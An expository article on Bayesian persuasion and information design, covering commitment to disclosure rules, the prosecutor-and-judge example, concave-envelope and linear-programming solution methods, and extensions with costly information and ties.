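# Bayesian persuasion and the value of committing to a disclosure rule

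## What it means to commit to a disclosure rule

In economic theory, Bayesian persuasion is the study of how one party, the sender, can influence what another party, the receiver, does by controlling what the receiver learns. A prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to order is a sender, and the judge who hears the results is the receiver. A school that sets its grading scale is also a sender, with employers as the receivers. The receiver knows how the information was produced and what the sender wants, so the theory does not rely on her being gullible. It is called "Bayesian" because she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

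Economists usually trace behaviour to what people want, what they are able to do and what they know. In his survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) derives from this list three ways of influencing people. One can change their payoffs with a bonus or a threat, make the desired act easier, or supply information without changing payoffs or options. "Persuasion" here means the third.

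Bayesian persuasion is also called information design, which can be compared with mechanism design, the older theory of how to write the rules of auctions, votes and contracts. A mechanism designer chooses the rules of the game and takes as given who knows what, while an information designer does the reverse. An auctioneer does mechanism design when choosing sealed bids over open bidding, and information design when deciding how closely bidders may inspect the painting. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) treats the field as a special case of mechanism design in which the designer has no control over outcomes and can only inform. Kamenica uses "Bayesian persuasion" and "information design" interchangeably, though he notes that economists tend to prefer the latter when the designer is a social planner or several receivers interact.

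### The model in six steps

The basic model has one sender and one receiver. At the start, neither knows the state ω, a fact that matters to the receiver's decision, and both hold the same prior μ₀ over the possible states. The sender chooses a disclosure rule π, which gives the probability π(s | ω) that the receiver sees message s when the state is ω. (This rule is also called a signal, an experiment or an information structure.) After seeing the message, the receiver takes an action a. Her payoff u(a, ω) and the sender's payoff v(a, ω) can both depend on the action and the state, and they may differ.

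Kamenica lays out the timing as follows:

1. The sender chooses a disclosure rule π.
2. The receiver sees which rule he chose.
3. A random draw from the prior μ₀ fixes the state ω.
4. A random draw from the rule's probabilities for that state fixes the message s.
5. The receiver sees s.
6. The receiver takes an action a.

The sender moves once, at step 1, before there is any state to know, and has no move after that.

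At step 5 the receiver turns her prior into a posterior, her probabilities after seeing the message. Bayes' rule gives it as

μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where the sum runs over all possible states ω′. Suppose that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and that a laboratory test finds a match for 80 percent of the guilty and 40 percent of the innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, 240 of the 300 guilty ones match, and so do 280 of the 700 innocent ones. A match therefore raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 240/520, or about 0.46. The absence of a match lowers it to 60/480, or 0.125.

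The receiver picks whichever action has the highest expected payoff given her posterior, behaviour that Kamenica calls mechanical. The sender anticipates this and looks for the rule that gives him the highest expected v. His problem is harder than hers because the set of possible rules is very large and because changing the rule alters both how often each message appears and what the receiver does when she sees it.

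### A prosecutor and a judge

The field's standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. If her posterior probability of guilt is μ, her expected payoff is μ from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting, so she convicts when μ is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts. This assumption matters little, because the prosecutor could adjust his disclosure rule slightly so that she strictly prefers to convict. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

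His disclosure rule is the investigation: whom to subpoena, which tests to run, what to ask the expert witness. Take the two simplest choices.

If he reveals nothing, the judge gets the same message whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Her posterior stays at 0.3, below her threshold, so she acquits everyone.

If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge learns the truth in every case and convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants.

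Information doesn't help the prosecutor if it leaves the judge's belief in guilt below the threshold for conviction. The laboratory test described above is honest and moderately informative, but even a match raises the judge's probability of guilt only to 0.46, so she acquits. Full disclosure is one of infinitely many rules, and nothing so far shows that it is the best one for the prosecutor, even though it leads to the conviction of every guilty defendant and the judge has no reason to convict anyone she believes is innocent.

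### What the sender gives up

In this literature, committing to a disclosure rule means being unable to depart from the announced rule once the state is realised. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), the committed rule generates the message after the state is realised, and the sender cannot replace that message with one he prefers.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), the working-paper version of the founding article, distinguishes two promises within the commitment assumption. The sender can promise to remain partly ignorant, and he can promise to report in full whatever he does learn. The prosecutor makes both promises. He may decline to order a DNA test, but if he orders one, the judge hears the result. A school can hardly avoid knowing how good its students are, but it can commit to a fixed way of turning that knowledge into grades, possibly coarse ones. The mathematics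 is the same in both cases.

The sender also never has to know the state. Bergemann and Morris stress that the message only has to depend on it. A prosecutor may never find out whether the defendant is guilty, and a doctor may not know what is wrong with the patient, but each can choose a procedure whose results depend on the truth.

In cheap talk, the sender makes none of these promises. In the model that goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), he already has better information than the receiver when he chooses his message. His messages don't directly affect his payoff and nobody can verify them, so he can lie freely. Models of verifiable disclosure fall between cheap talk and full commitment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes them as games in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

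In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) describe cheap talk and persuasion using the same two strategies. The sender has a messaging strategy, which has the same form as a disclosure rule, and the receiver has a strategy that assigns an action to each message. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, each strategy must be a best reply to the other, while under persuasion only the receiver's must be. Because commitment removes the constraint on the sender's strategy, the sender's best payoff with commitment is never lower than his best payoff from cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the same bound holds for the other standard communication games, including those where lying is costly or impossible.

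Suppose the prosecutor cannot commit to a disclosure rule, and the judge would convict whenever he said "guilty". He would then say "guilty" in every case, so the word would carry no information. Her posterior would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit. Kamenica and Lin confirm that in the only equilibrium outcome, the judge ignores him and always acquits. Even a commitment to simply telling the truth would therefore raise his conviction rate from zero to 30 percent.

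Under cheap talk, the receiver also does not learn the sender's rule in advance, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out. She has to infer it, and in equilibrium she infers it correctly. There may be several such equilibria, and one is always "babbling", in which she ignores every message and he therefore has no reason to make any of them informative. An announced and binding rule prevents this breakdown because it fixes what each message means before anyone sends it.

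### Can a real prosecutor commit?

The assumption is strong, and Kamenica's reasons for accepting it vary by application. For the courtroom, his main reason is legal. A prosecutor who wants a conviction will gladly share evidence that hurts the accused, and under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) he must also share evidence that helps. Brady admitted to taking part in a murder but said that his companion, Boblit, had done the killing, and the prosecution withheld a statement in which Boblit admitted this. The U.S. Supreme Court held that suppressing evidence favourable to an accused who has requested it violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith. Together, the prosecutor's own interest and the Brady duty come close to a rule of reporting everything.

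A prosecutor's legal duty to disclose evidence does not quite match the commitment in the model. The duty covers *material* evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Kyles v. Whitley* that evidence favourable to the defendant is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have changed the result. A prosecutor may judge, sincerely or out of self-interest, that a finding that weakens the case would not have changed the result. The duty is also too broad for the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that if an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor has to report it even though he never chose to generate that information.

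A legal duty to disclose is weaker than the commitment in the model, because people can break the duty, while the model's sender cannot depart from the rule once it is chosen. Evidence favourable to the defendant was concealed in 44 percent of the cases studied in a report by the National Registry of Exonerations, according to a summary by the UCI School of Social Ecology. Those cases were all wrongful convictions that later came to light, so the figure does not measure the rate of concealment in ordinary trials, which may be far lower.

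Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version of the game in which the prosecutor sees the result privately and may withhold some or all of it, provided that anything he does say is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ordered. The equilibrium outcomes are the same as before. In the courtroom example, this is because a judge who knows that a test took place but hears nothing about the result can infer that it hurt the prosecutor's case.

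Another objection is that a real prosecutor can order a second test if the first disappoints. Kamenica replies that the whole plan, "run test A, and if it finds nothing run test B", is itself a disclosure rule, because it maps guilt or innocence to probabilities over final reports. The prosecutor could have chosen it at step 1, so allowing later investigations adds nothing to what he can achieve. Kamenica gives a similar answer to the objection that no investigation can uncover the whole truth. One can redefine the state as the result of the most informative investigation available, and "reveal everything" then means "reveal all that anyone could find out".

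The answer about later investigations depends on the judge seeing them. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who commits to one public test but can then run more tests in private and show only the results he likes. In their example, the receiver chooses action 0 if she gives the good state a probability below one third, action 3 if she gives it more than two thirds, and action 2 in between. The sender always wants a higher action. If the public test leaves her belief at one half, he is tempted to run a private test that reveals the state, then show the result if the state is good and hide it if the state is bad. A receiver who suspects this will think the good state less likely if he shows her no further result.

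The persuasion payoff is the most a sender can get with full commitment. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives him this payoff when the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests he can run, and the best public test still leaves him something to gain by testing in secret and disclosing selectively. The problem disappears if she knows the number, because he can then run that many uninformative tests and show her every result, which proves that he is hiding nothing. The paper's main real example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval without registering them. The prosecutor's promise to reveal nothing is open to the same problem, because he would like to test in secret and come forward only with a match, whereas full disclosure leaves him nothing to discover in secret.

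### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is decades older than the name. In the 1960s the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired economists including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns to study the game theory of disarmament. One concern was that American negotiating tactics might reveal the contents of the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler's 1966 report analyzes a zero-sum game that two players repeat without end. Only one player knows which of two possible games it is, and the other can learn only by watching his moves. The informed player has to decide how much his moves should reveal. The report, which Aumann (2025) reprinted as *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, has separate sections for cases where he cannot benefit from his information in the long run, where he should disclose it, and where he should disclose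 part of it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why this is the same problem as theirs. Only the long-run average payoff counts, so the informed player's early moves have no direct effect on his payoff and serve only as messages. The equilibrium concept that Aumann and Maschler used also implicitly lets him commit. But Aumann and Maschler's result stayed within the theory of repeated games for about half a century.

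Models with an explicit sender came much later. In Carrillo and Brocas's working paper *A Theory of Influence*, whose published version appeared in 2007, one party decides how much evidence to collect, and all of it becomes public immediately. The ability to stop collecting is enough to benefit that party. In Rayo and Segal's *Optimal Information Disclosure* (2010), a sender draws prospects that differ in their profit to him and their relevance to the receiver. He typically does best by making some profitable but less relevant prospects indistinguishable from the ones she wants, so that she accepts both.

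Kamenica and Gentzkow's contribution in 2011 was to let the sender choose any disclosure rule, for any preferences and any prior. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the sender chooses only how many times to draw from a fixed two-valued source of evidence. Kamenica points out that the geometric method Aumann and Maschler devised for such problems works only when all rules are available, so it doesn't apply to Brocas and Carrillo's model, even though searching over one number ought to be easier than searching over every rule.

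## Finding the best rule with two or three states

Aumann and Maschler's geometric method works with the receiver's beliefs, so the sender does not have to compare disclosure rules one by one. With two states, its five steps require only a pencil and a ruler.

### Steps 1 and 2: from beliefs to payoffs

Step 1 is to find, for every posterior μ the receiver might hold, the action a*(μ) that gives her the highest expected payoff. It covers every posterior because we don't yet know which ones the sender's best rule will produce.

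Step 2 works out what each posterior is worth to the sender. His value function is

v̂(μ) = Σ μ(ω) v(a*(μ), ω),

where the sum runs over the states. It is his expected payoff when the receiver holds the posterior μ and acts on it. If she is indifferent between two actions, the usual convention is that she takes the one he prefers.

The posterior in this formula determines the receiver's action and also gives the probabilities the sender uses to value that action. He can use her probabilities because, as Kamenica points out, a receiver who knows the disclosure rule and applies Bayes' rule has well-calibrated beliefs. Among all the cases in which she puts the probability of guilt at 0.46, 46 percent of the defendants are guilty.

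The prosecutor values a conviction equally in both states, so only the judge's action matters to him. His value function is a single step in p, the judge's posterior probability of guilt. It is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 when p is 0.5 or more.

Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, gives an example with more shape. There are two equally likely states and four actions, and p is the probability of the second state. The receiver's expected payoffs are 1 − p from action a, 0.9 − 0.5p from b, 0.6 from c and 2p − 1 from d. Comparing them gives the range of beliefs over which each action is best for her:

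| Action | Best for the receiver when p is | Sender's expected payoff | Sender's payoff across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 − p | falls from 0.3 to 0.1 |
| b | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.2 − 2p | falls from 0.8 to 0 |
| c | 0.6 to 0.8 | 2p − 0.8 | rises from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| d | 0.8 to 1 | 3p − 2.3 | rises from 0.1 to 0.7 |

The value function is a jagged line with its two highest points at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. At each of these points the receiver is indifferent between two actions and, by convention, chooses the one the sender prefers.

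### Step 3: choosing posteriors instead of a rule

Every disclosure rule produces a distribution of posteriors, which is a list of the beliefs the receiver might end up with and the probability of each. The laboratory test from the previous section produces a posterior of 240/520 with probability 0.52 and one of 0.125 with probability 0.48. The sender's payoff depends only on this list, so he can choose the list directly if he knows which lists are possible.

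A distribution of posteriors is Bayes plausible if its average equals the prior. The laboratory test meets this condition, since its average posterior is 0.52 × 240/520 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a distribution of posteriors can come from a disclosure rule if and only if it is Bayes plausible.

To see that every rule passes the test, let τ(s) = Σ π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) be the overall probability of message s, and let μₛ be the posterior after that message. Bayes' rule can then be written as

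μₛ(ω) τ(s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω).

When we sum both sides over all messages, the right-hand side becomes μ₀(ω), because the probabilities π(s | ω) sum to 1 for any given state. The left-hand side becomes the average posterior, which therefore equals the prior whatever rule the sender chose.

For the converse, start with any Bayes-plausible list of posteriors μₛ and weights τ(s), and construct the rule

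π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(s) / μ₀(ω).

For each state, these numbers sum to 1 over the messages because Bayes plausibility makes Σ μₛ(ω) τ(s) equal to μ₀(ω), so they are valid probabilities. Message s appears with total probability τ(s), since the entries of μₛ sum to 1 over the states. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / τ(s), which equals μₛ(ω), as intended. The construction requires only that the prior give every state positive probability.

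The sender cannot raise the receiver's belief on average, but he can spread it out around that average in any way he likes.

The sender also needs few messages. The receiver's expected payoffs are linear in her beliefs, so an action that is best at two posteriors is also best at any average of them. If two messages lead her to the same action, the sender can therefore merge them without changing what she does. He needs at most one message per action, which is in effect a recommendation that she is willing to follow. Kamenica adds that he never needs more messages than there are states, so with two states he needs at most two.

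### Step 4: drawing the concave envelope

The value function can be graphed with the posterior on the horizontal axis. Suppose the sender's rule leads to one of two posteriors, μₗ below the prior μ₀ and μₕ above it. The average posterior must equal the prior, so the probability of μₕ is (μ₀ − μₗ)/(μₕ − μₗ). A straight line joining the points on the graph at μₗ and μₕ has a height at μ₀ equal to the sender's expected payoff, because it averages the two values with the same weights. His best rule is the one whose line is highest at the prior.

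Doing this for every possible prior traces out the concave envelope V, which is the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v̂. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. No rule can beat it. Since V lies on or above v̂, the sender's average payoff is at most the average of V over the posteriors. Since V is concave, that average is at most V at the average posterior, which is the prior. The persuasion payoff is therefore V(μ₀). The sender gains from disclosure exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v̂(μ₀), his payoff from saying nothing. (A sender with state-independent preferences who cannot commit is held to a lower curve, the quasiconcave envelope.)

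In the courtroom, the envelope is V(p) = min(2p, 1), which rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and is flat from there. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, so the prosecutor can get a conviction 60 percent of the time, twice as often as with full disclosure. The line above the prior ends at p = 0 and p = 0.5, which are the posteriors he should aim for. Their weighted average has to be 0.3, so the posterior 0.5 has weight 0.6 and the posterior 0 has weight 0.4.

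In Mensch's example, the string rises from 0.3 at p = 0 to 0.8 at p = 0.2, stays level until p = 0.8, and then falls to 0.7 at p = 1. With a prior of 0.5, the sender gets 0.8 by producing the posteriors 0.2 and 0.8 with equal probability. He would get 0.2 by disclosing nothing and 0.5 by disclosing everything.

### Step 5: recovering the message probabilities

The formula from step 3 turns the posteriors back into a rule. Call the prosecutor's two messages "guilty" and "innocent". A guilty defendant produces the message "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1. An innocent one produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 and the message "innocent" with probability 1 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7. For 1,000 defendants the result is:

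| | Message "guilty" | Message "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 guilty defendants | 300 | 0 |
| 700 innocent defendants | 300 | 400 |
| Judge's posterior probability of guilt | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge's action | convict | acquit |

The best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow stress how odd it looks that the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants when she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. The prosecutor cannot do better, because the judge is willing to convict on a message only if at least half of the people she convicts on it are guilty. Only 300 of the 1,000 defendants are guilty, so she convicts at most 600.

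For Mensch's sender, the same formula gives a test that reports the true state 80 percent of the time, whichever state it is.

The envelope touches the value function at both of the prosecutor's posteriors, so a further public test would not raise his payoff after either message. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this holds for every optimal rule.

### What the judge gains

The judge gains nothing from the investigation in this example. She convicts 300 guilty defendants and acquits 400 innocent ones, so she is right 70 percent of the time. With no information she would acquit everyone and also be right 70 percent of the time. The investigation changes her mistakes from acquitting 300 guilty people to convicting 300 innocent ones, and her payoff function counts the two as equally bad.

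A court that took wrongful convictions more seriously would set a higher threshold. If the judge convicts only when p is at least 0.9, the envelope rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.9 and equals one third at the prior. The prosecutor secures about 333 convictions per 1,000 defendants, and only about 33 of those convicted are innocent. A judge with this threshold regards a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The 33⅓ wrongful convictions are therefore as bad for her as acquitting all 300 guilty defendants, so she is again no better off than with no information.

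The prosecutor has to reveal more to this stricter judge, whose preferences are further from his own. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can make the best rule either more or less informative.

The judge gains nothing because acquittal, which she would choose with no information, is still one of her best actions after either message. Some receivers do benefit. With no information, Mensch's receiver would choose action b and get 0.65. The sender's best rule gives her 0.8 when her posterior is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8, an average of 0.7. She gains because action b would give her only 0.5 at the posterior of 0.8. Full disclosure would give her 1.

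### When disclosure helps the sender

If the value function is concave, it equals its concave envelope, so no rule does better than disclosing nothing. If it is strictly convex, any line between two points on its graph lies above the graph, and moving the points farther apart raises the line, so full disclosure is the unique best rule.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show both cases with a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The best policy for society, ω, is a number between 0 and 1. The politician wants to match ω and chooses her expected value of it, m. The lobbyist prefers the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed extreme position above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much his preference depends on ω. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one they prefer. When the lobbyist's expected payoff is expanded, every term except (2α − 1)m²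 has the same average under every rule. He should therefore commission a study that reveals everything if α is above one half, since his payoff is then convex in m, and no study if α is below one half.

The position ω*, however extreme, does not affect which study the lobbyist chooses, because the average loss it causes is the same whatever the politician learns. This lobbyist also never wants a slanted study. Industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, and Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that in those cases the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be able to distort results afterwards, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

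The prosecutor's step function is neither concave nor convex. For such cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow have a test with two conditions that does not require drawing anything. The first is that there is information the sender would share, meaning some belief μ such that, if he privately held it, he would rather have the receiver act on μ than on the prior. Without this, disclosure never helps him. The second is that at the prior the receiver prefers her default action, the one she takes with no information, by some margin. When both hold, the sender gains from disclosure.

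The proof constructs a rule with two posteriors. One is a belief μₕ that the sender would share. The other lies in the opposite direction from the prior, close enough to it that the receiver keeps her default action. The sender gets a better outcome when the first occurs, and when the second occurs the receiver does what she would have done anyway. If she has finitely many actions, such a nearby belief can fail to exist only at exceptional priors where she is exactly indifferent between actions.

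It can fail, though, as it would if the prior in Mensch's example were 0.2. The sender would share the news that p is 0.8, but he cannot gain from disclosure because the envelope and the value function are both 0.8 at p = 0.2. At that prior the receiver is indifferent between actions a and b, so the bad news that must balance the good news leads her to choose a.

### Why bad news is conclusive

When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a similar result for any worst action, meaning one that the sender ranks strictly below every other action in every state. Under an optimal rule, a receiver who takes such an action is certain that it is the right one for her.

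Suppose instead that the judge sometimes acquitted while giving guilt a positive probability. The prosecutor could reveal guilt in some of the guilty cases where she would have received the same message, and still send that message in the rest. She would convict in the cases he revealed. In the rest she would be even surer of innocence and would still acquit. The new rule would produce more convictions, so the original was not the best.

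With two states, certainty about the action amounts to certainty about the state, but with more states it may not. If the judge distinguishes an innocent defendant who was at the scene from one who was elsewhere, she can be certain that she should acquit without knowing which of the two she is acquitting. The result also requires a single action that the sender likes least in every state. Mensch's example has no such action, since the sender likes d least in the first state and b least in the second, and the best rule there never makes the receiver certain of anything.

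### The picture with three states

With three states, each posterior is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the other points stand for mixtures. Each of the receiver's actions is best over a convex region, and these regions divide up the triangle. The value function can be drawn as a height above each point. When the sender cares only about the action, the function is flat over each region. The concave envelope is like a sheet stretched over the top, and its height above the prior is the persuasion payoff. The sender needs at most three posteriors, placed around the prior so that their weighted average equals it.

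Suppose a foundation can fund project 1, project 2 or neither. In state 0 both projects are bad, in state 1 only project 1 is good, and in state 2 only project 2 is good. The foundation's payoff is 1 from funding a good project and −2 from funding a bad one, so it funds a project only when the probability that the project is good is at least two thirds. An adviser designs the evaluation and gets 1 if the foundation funds either project. The prior probabilities of states 0, 1 and 2 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

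On the map, each project has a small triangular region at its own corner, and "fund neither" covers everything else, including the prior. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) analyses persuasion problems like this one, where the receiver takes a safe action at the prior and takes each risky action only with strong evidence for its state.

Lipnowski and Mathevet showed in 2017 that the adviser needs to consider only the corner points of the regions in the triangle, a result that Mensch builds on. There are seven here: the three corners of the triangle and four points on its edges where the foundation is indifferent. The best rule uses three of them. With probability 0.45, the foundation believes that project 1 is good with probability two-thirds and that the state is 0 with probability one-third. With probability 0.45, it holds the matching belief about project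 2. With probability 0.1, it is certain that both projects are bad. These beliefs average to the prior, and the foundation funds a project 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under full disclosure and never if the adviser says nothing. If q is the probability of state 0, the envelope here is min(1, 1.5(1 − q)), a sloping plane that meets a flat top.

### Ties at the threshold

The prosecutor's best rule leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the best rule leaves the receiver unable to rule out any state, she is indifferent between two actions, except under special sender preferences that a slight change would remove. A sender who left her strictly convinced would be giving her stronger evidence than he needed to.

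If the judge acquits when her posterior is exactly 0.5, the rule above is worthless to the prosecutor, but a slight adjustment recovers nearly all of its value. If he changes the rule to produce a posterior of 0.51 instead, she convicts 58.8 percent of the time. By moving that posterior closer to 0.5, he can bring the conviction rate as close to 60 percent as he likes, but he can never reach it, so no rule is best for him.

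The fix can fail, however. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) changes the courtroom example so that the judge can sentence a convicted defendant to either life imprisonment or death, and is indifferent between the two at every belief. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence, which he considers immoral. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in his favour, his best rule produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5 with equal probability and gives him 0.5. If she breaks them against him, the same rule gives him −0.5, and his best choice is to reveal nothing and get 0. Making her more certain of guilt doesn't help, because she is still indifferent between the two sentences. Every payoff between 0 and 0.5 is possible in some equilibrium.

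Lipnowski and colleagues give a sufficient condition for finite problems that is easy to check. If every action that is ever a best choice for the receiver is also her only best choice at some belief, the sender gets the full persuasion payoff in every equilibrium. He can shift each posterior slightly towards the belief at which the action he wants is her only best choice, and he can make the resulting loss as small as he likes. They also prove that almost all receiver payoffs meet the condition when there are finitely many states and actions, so in that mathematical sense ties very rarely cause trouble. Real receivers may face such ties more often than this result suggests, though, since people do choose between options that matter greatly to someone else and not at all to them.

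A sender who is slightly wrong about the receiver's payoffs faces the same danger. In an example from *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026), a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified and chooses who will write her references. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract or offer a long one, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to her. If the recruiter values the two contracts equally for a qualified candidate, he is willing to offer the long one when he is certain she is qualified, and full disclosure gives her 0.5. If the long contract is worth even slightly less to him than the short one, he never offers it, and her best possible payoff drops below 0.1. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that in every finite model a sender's payoff is robust to small errors of this kind exactly when it is robust to how the receiver breaks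 ties.

### When information is costly

The drawing method also works when investigations are costly, provided that the cost takes a particular form. Let H(μ) measure the uncertainty in a belief μ, where H is concave so that information reduces uncertainty on average. The usual choice is entropy, −Σ μ(ω) ln μ(ω), which is zero at certainty and largest when all states are equally likely. Suppose a disclosure rule costs k times the expected fall in H from the prior μ₀ to the posterior. Kamenica shows that the sender then maximises the average of v̂(μ) + kH(μ) over Bayes-plausible distributions, since the only other term, kH(μ₀), is the same for every rule. One draws the envelope of v̂ + kH instead of v̂ and proceeds as before.

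When k = 2, the prosecutor's best posteriors are now about 0.10 and 0.5, and the judge convicts about 50 percent of the time. Entropy is steepest near certainty, so the last step toward proving innocence adds the most to the cost, and the prosecutor stops before it. About 17 percent of guilty defendants go free, so the judge is no longer certain when she acquits. The prosecutor's payoff after costs is about 0.30, compared with 0.21 from the investigation that was best when evidence was free. If k is above about 11.5, he does not investigate. The judge is right 70 percent of the time whatever the value of k.

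In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) prove a more general version in which the cost depends on a fixed reference belief instead of the prior. This suits cases such as a drug trial, whose price shouldn't depend on what people believed beforehand. They also show that a rise in k never benefits the sender but sometimes benefits the receiver, because it can lead the sender to reveal facts that are more useful to the receiver.

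*Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) extends this approach by letting the principal, who acts as the sender, also pay to change the agent's decision rule at each posterior. The payoff at each posterior then includes the best such payment, and the principal still finds the optimal information by drawing the envelope.

The method does not work with other costs. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of a test for two states, L and R, that reports L correctly with probability ρ_L and R correctly with probability ρ_R, and costs ρ_L + ρ_R. A test that always reports L has ρ_L = 1 and ρ_R = 0, so it costs 1 even though it reveals nothing. No measure of uncertainty can produce that cost, because the test does not reduce uncertainty.

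## Finding the best rule with many states

The drawing method needs one dimension for each state after the first, plus one for the sender's payoff. With four states, the possible beliefs form a tetrahedron, so graphing the value function would take a fourth dimension. The concave envelope still exists, but Kamenica points out that it no longer gives the solution, because nobody can draw it and read off the posteriors.

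The method that replaces drawing the concave envelope depends on the problem. Linear programming works for any payoffs if there are finitely many states and they can be listed. If the state is a number and only the receiver's expectation of it matters to the sender, we can again draw a graph, though not the concave envelope. For other problems with a continuum of states, the main tool is duality, a way of proving that a proposed rule is the best.

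### Recommendations the receiver will follow

As the last section showed, every message can be a recommendation to take some action. Let π(a | ω) be the probability that he recommends action a in state ω. The receiver follows the recommendation if no other action b looks better to her after she hears it:

Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every action b,

where the sum runs over the states. This is the obedience constraint. Bayes' rule would also divide each term by the overall probability of the recommendation, but that is the same positive number throughout, so we can drop it. What is left is linear in the unknowns π(a | ω).

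The sender's expected payoff, Σ Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω), is also linear. His problem is therefore a linear program, in which a linear function is maximised subject to linear constraints. The constraints here are obedience and the requirement that the probabilities in each state be non-negative and sum to 1. Standard software solves very large linear programs.

Let x be the probability that the prosecutor's rule recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and y the probability when he is innocent. The judge obeys "convict" if 0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0, and she obeys "acquit" if 0.7(1 − y) − 0.3(1 − x) ≥ 0. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y. Raising x increases his payoff and loosens both constraints, so x = 1. The constraint on "convict" then limits y to 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, and the constraint on "acquit" holds strictly. The drawing gave the same rule and the same conviction rate of 60 percent.

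The linear program is more useful when there are too many states to draw the problem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) gives an example in which an adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor. Each stock is independently low, moderate or high, with equal probability. The investor cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for a low stock, slightly more than 1 for a moderate one and 2 for a high one. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others. There are nine states, so beliefs have eight dimensions, but the linear program has only 18 unknowns.

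Full disclosure gives the adviser 1/3, because the investor picks a high stock whenever there is one. Disclosing nothing also gives 1/3. The best rule is to recommend the moderate stock when exactly one is moderate, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. It gives 5/9, the probability that at least one stock is moderate, so no rule could do better. The investor slightly prefers to follow the recommendation. If exactly one stock is moderate, the recommended stock returns slightly more than 1, while the other is equally likely to return 0 or 2, an average of 1. If the recommendation is random, the two stocks are equally good on average.

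The constraints also describe every outcome a sender could achieve, whatever he wants. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) therefore first find the attainable outcomes and then choose among them. They call these outcomes Bayes correlated equilibria in the general case of many receivers. In their example, a bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays gets 0.9 if the bank is solvent and −1 if it is not, and one who runs gets 0. If he runs on an insolvent bank with probability r and on a solvent one with probability s, the obedience constraints reduce to r ≥ 0.1 + 0.9s. A regulator who wants as few runs as possible chooses s = 0 and r = 0.1, so the depositor stays with nine in ten insolvent banks. A regulator who wanted runs on every insolvent bank and no others would choose s = 0 and r = 1 from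 the same set.

Extra constraints are easy to add if they are linear too. In *Constrained Information Design*, Doval and Skreta (2021) consider a judge who has time either to hear the prosecutor or to consult her own source, so he must offer her at least the payoff she could get from that source. Suppose her source would let her judge 80 percent of cases correctly. The prosecutor then faces the extra constraint 0.3x + 0.7(1 − y) ≥ 0.8. He still sets x = 1, but y falls from 3/7 to 2/7 and the conviction rate falls to 50 percent. Doval and Skreta show that, in general, a sender with N states and K extra constraints needs at most N + K posteriors. This bound is three in the courtroom example, but they find that the prosecutor never needs more than two.

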